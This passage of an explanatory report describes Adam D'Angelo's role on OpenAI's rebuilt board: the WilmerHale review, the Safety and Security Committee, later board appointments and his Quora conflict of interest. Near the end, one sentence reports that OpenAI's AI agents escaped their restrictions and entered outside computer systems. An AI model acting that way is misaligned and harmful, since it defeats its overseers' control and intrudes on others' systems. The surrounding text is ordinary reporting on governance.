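D'Angelo probably kept his seat because he was acceptable to both sides. Altman needed the agreement of at least two of the three independent directors, who had little reason to hand the whole board to people they barely knew. They could trust D'Angelo because he had voted with them, and Altman could trust him enough to negotiate with him. D'Angelo's conflict of interest over Quora does not seem to have prevented the deal, and Altman publicly defended his place on the board a week later.

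OpenAI confirmed the new board on 29 November and said that Microsoft would join it as a non-voting observer. D'Angelo now held one of three votes, a share that would shrink as the board grew. Fortune (2023) reported that Taylor planned to build a "qualified, diverse board" and had not said how many more directors he would add.

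## What has D'Angelo said and done on the rebuilt board?

On 29 November 2023, the day OpenAI confirmed its new three-member board, a technology columnist complained in *OpenAI's board needs to say something* (2023) that the directors' silence about the failed dismissal was "growing quite loud". Earlier that year, the columnist had run into D'Angelo at an AI conference in San Francisco, where D'Angelo was talking about Poe, and was curious whether the board was replacing the directors who had left. In three public conversations over the next two years, D'Angelo again spoke as the head of Quora about AI and its future.

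### His public statements about AI

*Bringing AI to the Masses* (D'Angelo and George, 2024) is a conversation mostly about Poe and the business of AI. David George is a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which published the interview on 20 March 2024. OpenAI had announced the results of the WilmerHale review twelve days earlier, but neither man brought up Altman's removal.

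D'Angelo said he was "personally the most excited just about scale", meaning the gains from training larger models with more computing power. He expected "road bumps", but thought the industry had enough money and talent to get past them, and that exponential progress would continue for many years. He said only a few companies could afford to compete at the frontier, naming OpenAI, Google, "maybe Anthropic" and possibly Meta. He thought those companies could earn good profits, but that a company that fell six months or a year behind would face "brutal" competition.

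These views suggest that D'Angelo did not want AI development to slow down, although he was also promoting a product that depends on better models. The main flaw in AI that he discussed was hallucination, when chatbots state false things as fact. He saw it partly as an opportunity for startups, because customers will accept occasional mistakes from a cheap new service that they would not accept from Google.

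Four months later, D'Angelo was more specific about timing. At an event in San Francisco on 24 July 2024, he predicted that artificial general intelligence, or AI as capable as a human, would probably arrive "within five to 15 years" and would be a "very, very important change". He was speaking with Jonathan Siddharth, the chief executive of Turing, the AI services company that hosted the event (Turing, 2024). The quotations appear in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Director Says Artificial General Intelligence May Be 5 Years Out*, which took them from the financial website Seeking Alpha. Turing's recording, *AGI Icons 2*, also has a chapter of under four minutes on safety, but D'Angelo's views on the subject are not clear from the chapter's title.

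In November 2025 he debated Amjad Masad, the chief executive of the coding company Replit, on the podcast The a16z Show. The episode, *Amjad Masad & Adam D'Angelo* (2025), summarises his position as "we're 5 years from automating remote work", which would mean about 2030. That is close to the early end of the range he gave in 2024 for general intelligence, but automating remote work is a narrower goal, so he had not necessarily shortened his forecast. Masad was more sceptical, and thought that the industry was "brute-forcing intelligence without understanding it". None of the episode's twelve chapter titles refers to OpenAI's board.

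D'Angelo's views on the speed of AI progress are therefore much easier to find in these conversations than his views on its dangers or on how OpenAI should be run. The main evidence of his part in OpenAI's decisions is what the company has published.

### The WilmerHale review

Altman told staff on 29 November 2023 that Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo would oversee an independent review of the removal. In an update on 8 December, OpenAI named only Taylor and Summers as members of the committee in charge. The company did not explain the change, but an obvious reason was that D'Angelo would have been supervising an inquiry into his own decision.

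Taylor and Summers interviewed several law firms and chose two lawyers from WilmerHale, Anjan Sahni and Hallie Levin. The two directors had played no part in the removal, but they had joined the board under the deal that brought Altman back, and he had accepted both of them.

WilmerHale's lawyers reviewed more than 30,000 documents and held dozens of interviews, including with executives, members of the old board and that board's advisers. When OpenAI announced the results on 8 March 2024, it thanked "current and former Board members" for cooperating. D'Angelo was the only current director who had also sat on the old board, so he very probably gave evidence.

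The lawyers concluded that a "breakdown in trust" between the old board and Altman led to his removal. They also found that the board's public statement of 17 November accurately described its decision and reasons, and that the directors acted within their "broad discretion". Taylor told reporters that the review had found the directors acted in good faith, according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation into his ouster* (2024).

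WilmerHale was more critical of how the directors removed Altman. It found that they acted on a shortened timetable and did not warn important stakeholders, make a full inquiry or give Altman a chance to respond. They expected his removal to ease problems within OpenAI's management and did not foresee that it would destabilise the company. D'Angelo shares responsibility for these failures with the other three directors.

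WilmerHale's best-known finding is that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". The firm found that the directors had the power to dismiss him, but that his conduct did not require them to use it. These findings leave room for a reasonable board to have either kept or dismissed him.

The finding also does not clear Altman of the charge that he was "not consistently candid". WilmerHale confirmed that this was the directors' real reason, but OpenAI reported no conclusion on whether they were right. Press reports emphasised different parts of the result. AP News' *OpenAI has 'full confidence' in CEO Sam Altman after investigation* (2024) led with the board's support for Altman, while Gerut (2024), in *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board*, put the "loss of trust" in the headline.

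The committee of Taylor and Summers released only a summary of the findings, and OpenAI kept the full report private. The summary contains no specific incident and does not mention the Sutskever memo. WilmerHale said it had evaluated the management and governance issues raised with the old board. Those should have included the memo's accusations, but outsiders cannot see what the lawyers concluded about them.

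### What "unanimously" shows about D'Angelo

"We have unanimously concluded that Sam and Greg are the right leaders for OpenAI," Taylor said in the announcement. He spoke as chair of a board that had consisted of himself, Summers and D'Angelo, so "we" most naturally includes D'Angelo. At a minimum, this means D'Angelo did not vote against keeping Altman.

OpenAI did not say whether D'Angelo took part in the decision. He had a good reason to recuse himself, because the board was responding to an inquiry into his own conduct. Taylor and Summers could still have called their decision unanimous without him.

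Taylor and Summers had recommended keeping Altman and held two of the three votes, so D'Angelo could not have changed the outcome. His agreement was still useful to Altman, because an open dissent from the only remaining member of the old board would have embarrassed OpenAI and invited more questions about a report that the company did not intend to publish.

It is also unclear how much of the evidence D'Angelo saw. WilmerHale briefed the committee several times, and the committee then made its recommendation to the full board. OpenAI's account does not indicate whether D'Angelo received the lawyers' full findings or only a shorter version.

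In November 2023 the old directors had decided whether they could trust Altman, but in March 2024 the board was deciding whether he should keep running a company that nearly all its staff had threatened to leave without him. A director could support keeping him and still believe that the earlier decision had been justified.

### The dispute with the former directors

Toner and McCauley responded to the review with a joint statement, quoted in Techlife News' *OpenAI has full confidence in CEO Sam Altman after investigation* (2024). They wished the new board well but said they had told the investigators that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight" should be unacceptable. The statement shows that WilmerHale had heard their complaints and that the outcome had not satisfied them.

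In The Economist in May 2024, they argued more broadly that AI companies could not be trusted to regulate themselves. They also objected that OpenAI had given few details to justify the conclusion about Altman's conduct and had not released the investigators' report. This is their strongest criticism of the review, because OpenAI was asking the public to accept that Altman should stay on the basis of a report the public could not read.

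Taylor and Summers replied in the same magazine at the end of the month. They rejected the two women's account and said that WilmerHale had examined the matter thoroughly, with ample input from both women. They also wrote that they found Altman forthcoming during six months of almost daily contact. That is useful evidence of how he treated the new board, but it is weak evidence of how he had treated the old one, which had much less contact with him and dealt with him before his dismissal.

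D'Angelo did not sign the reply. This is weak evidence of his views, since Taylor and Summers had run the review and were the natural people to defend it, and the other members of the enlarged board did not sign either. But he was the only director who could have used his own experience on the board to compare Altman's behaviour before and after the removal.

WilmerHale found that the decision to remove Altman "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security", yet Toner later testified about models that had skipped safety reviews. Both accounts can be true if the directors were objecting to poor information from Altman about safety, rather than to the danger of a particular product. Taylor told reporters that it was "simply a breakdown in trust", which left out what the directors had stopped trusting Altman about.

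### A larger board and a safety committee

The board that endorsed Altman also gave him back his seat and elected three new directors. The commentary *OpenAI the board expands* called Altman "one very solid vote for Sam Altman" and asked who the other three were. D'Angelo's share of the vote fell from one in three to one in seven. More directors joined over the next two and a half years.

| When | Who joined | Background |
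|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Sue Desmond-Hellmann | Former chief executive of the Gates Foundation |
| March 2024 | Nicole Seligman | Former general counsel of Sony |
| March 2024 | Fidji Simo | Chief executive of the grocery delivery company Instacart |
| June 2024 | Paul Nakasone | Retired general and former director of the National Security Agency |
| August 2024 | Zico Kolter | Professor at Carnegie Mellon University |
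| January 2025 | Adebayo Ogunlesi | Senior managing director at the investment company BlackRock |
| July 2026 | David Vélez | Chief executive of the digital bank Nubank |
| July 2026 | Robin Vince | Chief executive of the bank BNY |
| September 2026 | Paul Christiano | AI safety researcher |

OpenAI made other changes in March 2024 that addressed some of the old board's problems. It set up an anonymous whistleblower hotline, so staff with complaints would no longer have to rely on a disappearing email to selected directors. It also adopted new governance guidelines, strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy and added board committees.

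D'Angelo's most important known assignment came in May 2024, when OpenAI created the Safety and Security Committee. The Deep View's *What even is AGI, anyway?* lists the committee's first members as Taylor, who chaired it, D'Angelo, Seligman and Altman. They had 90 days to evaluate OpenAI's safeguards as the company began training a new frontier model. Altman, whom D'Angelo had voted to dismiss six months earlier, was helping to judge the safety work of the company he ran, which was a weakness in the committee's design.

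OpenAI corrected this in September 2024, when Altman and Taylor left the committee and Kolter became its chair. D'Angelo and Seligman stayed, and Nakasone joined. Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, reported that the committee has the final say on whether OpenAI releases a new model. This gives it more direct power over OpenAI's products than the old board's independent directors used in practice, since they sometimes learned of a release only afterwards.

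It is well established that D'Angelo was on the committee in 2024, but only likely that he has been on it since the restructuring. An automated fact check on Longterm Wiki's *OpenAI Foundation* rates the claim that he was a member in October 2025 as "confirmed", with 95% confidence. But the OpenAI announcement behind the check names him only as an independent director of the OpenAI Foundation, not as a member of the committee.

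That restructuring, which OpenAI completed in October 2025, turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must also pursue a stated public purpose. The OpenAI Foundation formally controls it. In agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI promised to put safety and security ahead of financial considerations, according to Fortune (2025). Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, sits on the Foundation's board but can only observe meetings of the company's board, so he has no vote on the company's commercial decisions. Most of the other Foundation directors, including D'Angelo, serve on both boards.

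D'Angelo would find it much harder to help remove a chief executive today. Removal now requires a two-thirds vote, so each outside director who joins tends to increase the number he would have to persuade.

The 2026 appointments added expertise in banking and AI safety. OpenAI named Vélez and Vince, two banking CEOs, as it considered selling shares to the public, possibly in 2027 (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*). Christiano helped develop a central method for training chatbots from human feedback while he worked at OpenAI, then left in 2021 and founded an AI safety research centre. He joined the Foundation's board and its Safety and Security Committee after a series of incidents in which OpenAI's AI agents had escaped their restrictions and entered outside computer systems.

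Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, wrote that there was a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI in the very near term. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on course to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. The statement, which he published when he joined, explains a director's worries far more explicitly than anything in D'Angelo's conversation with George. D'Angelo had joined eight years earlier, when OpenAI was a small research organisation and few people outside the field were asking what its directors believed.

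Summers resigned in November 2025, according to *AI Culture*, a web page critical of OpenAI. That left Taylor and D'Angelo as the only remaining directors from the three-person board that had taken Altman back. D'Angelo has seen Altman deal with two very different boards, and newer directors can ask him what went wrong in 2023.

### His new position at Quora

In November 2026 D'Angelo stepped down as Quora's chief executive and became executive chair of its board. John Peacock succeeded him as chief executive.

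The change reduces his conflict of interest but does not end it. Peacock now runs Quora day to day, so D'Angelo should be less involved in the prices Poe pays for models or the features it builds to compete with ChatGPT. But an executive chair still helps lead a company, and as a director he still owes a duty to Quora. He also invested his own money in the business, and his change of job does not remove that financial interest.

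In 2024, D'Angelo told George that Quora was spending millions of dollars on running AI models for Poe's users, and that most of that money went to the large model providers. He also said that a big AI developer with enough staff could build a good consumer product and sell it directly, though he thought most developers were not in that position. OpenAI was plainly one of the developers that could. But Poe was a bet that people would want many different models, and some of the products on it ran on OpenAI's technology, so D'Angelo's strategy did not require OpenAI to fail.

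Poe's finances may have made the relationship more sensitive. While he was still chief executive, D'Angelo announced layoffs and said that Quora's profitable question-and-answer site would stop subsidising Poe, according to LAFFAZ's *Quora Cuts Staff Across Teams*. Poe now has to cover its own costs, and model fees are among the largest. An OpenAI price rise that Quora could once have absorbed might now threaten Poe.

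He can still recuse himself when OpenAI's board discusses something that affects Poe. OpenAI announced its stronger conflict-of-interest policy without describing it, so it is unclear whether the rules treat an executive chair differently from a chief executive.
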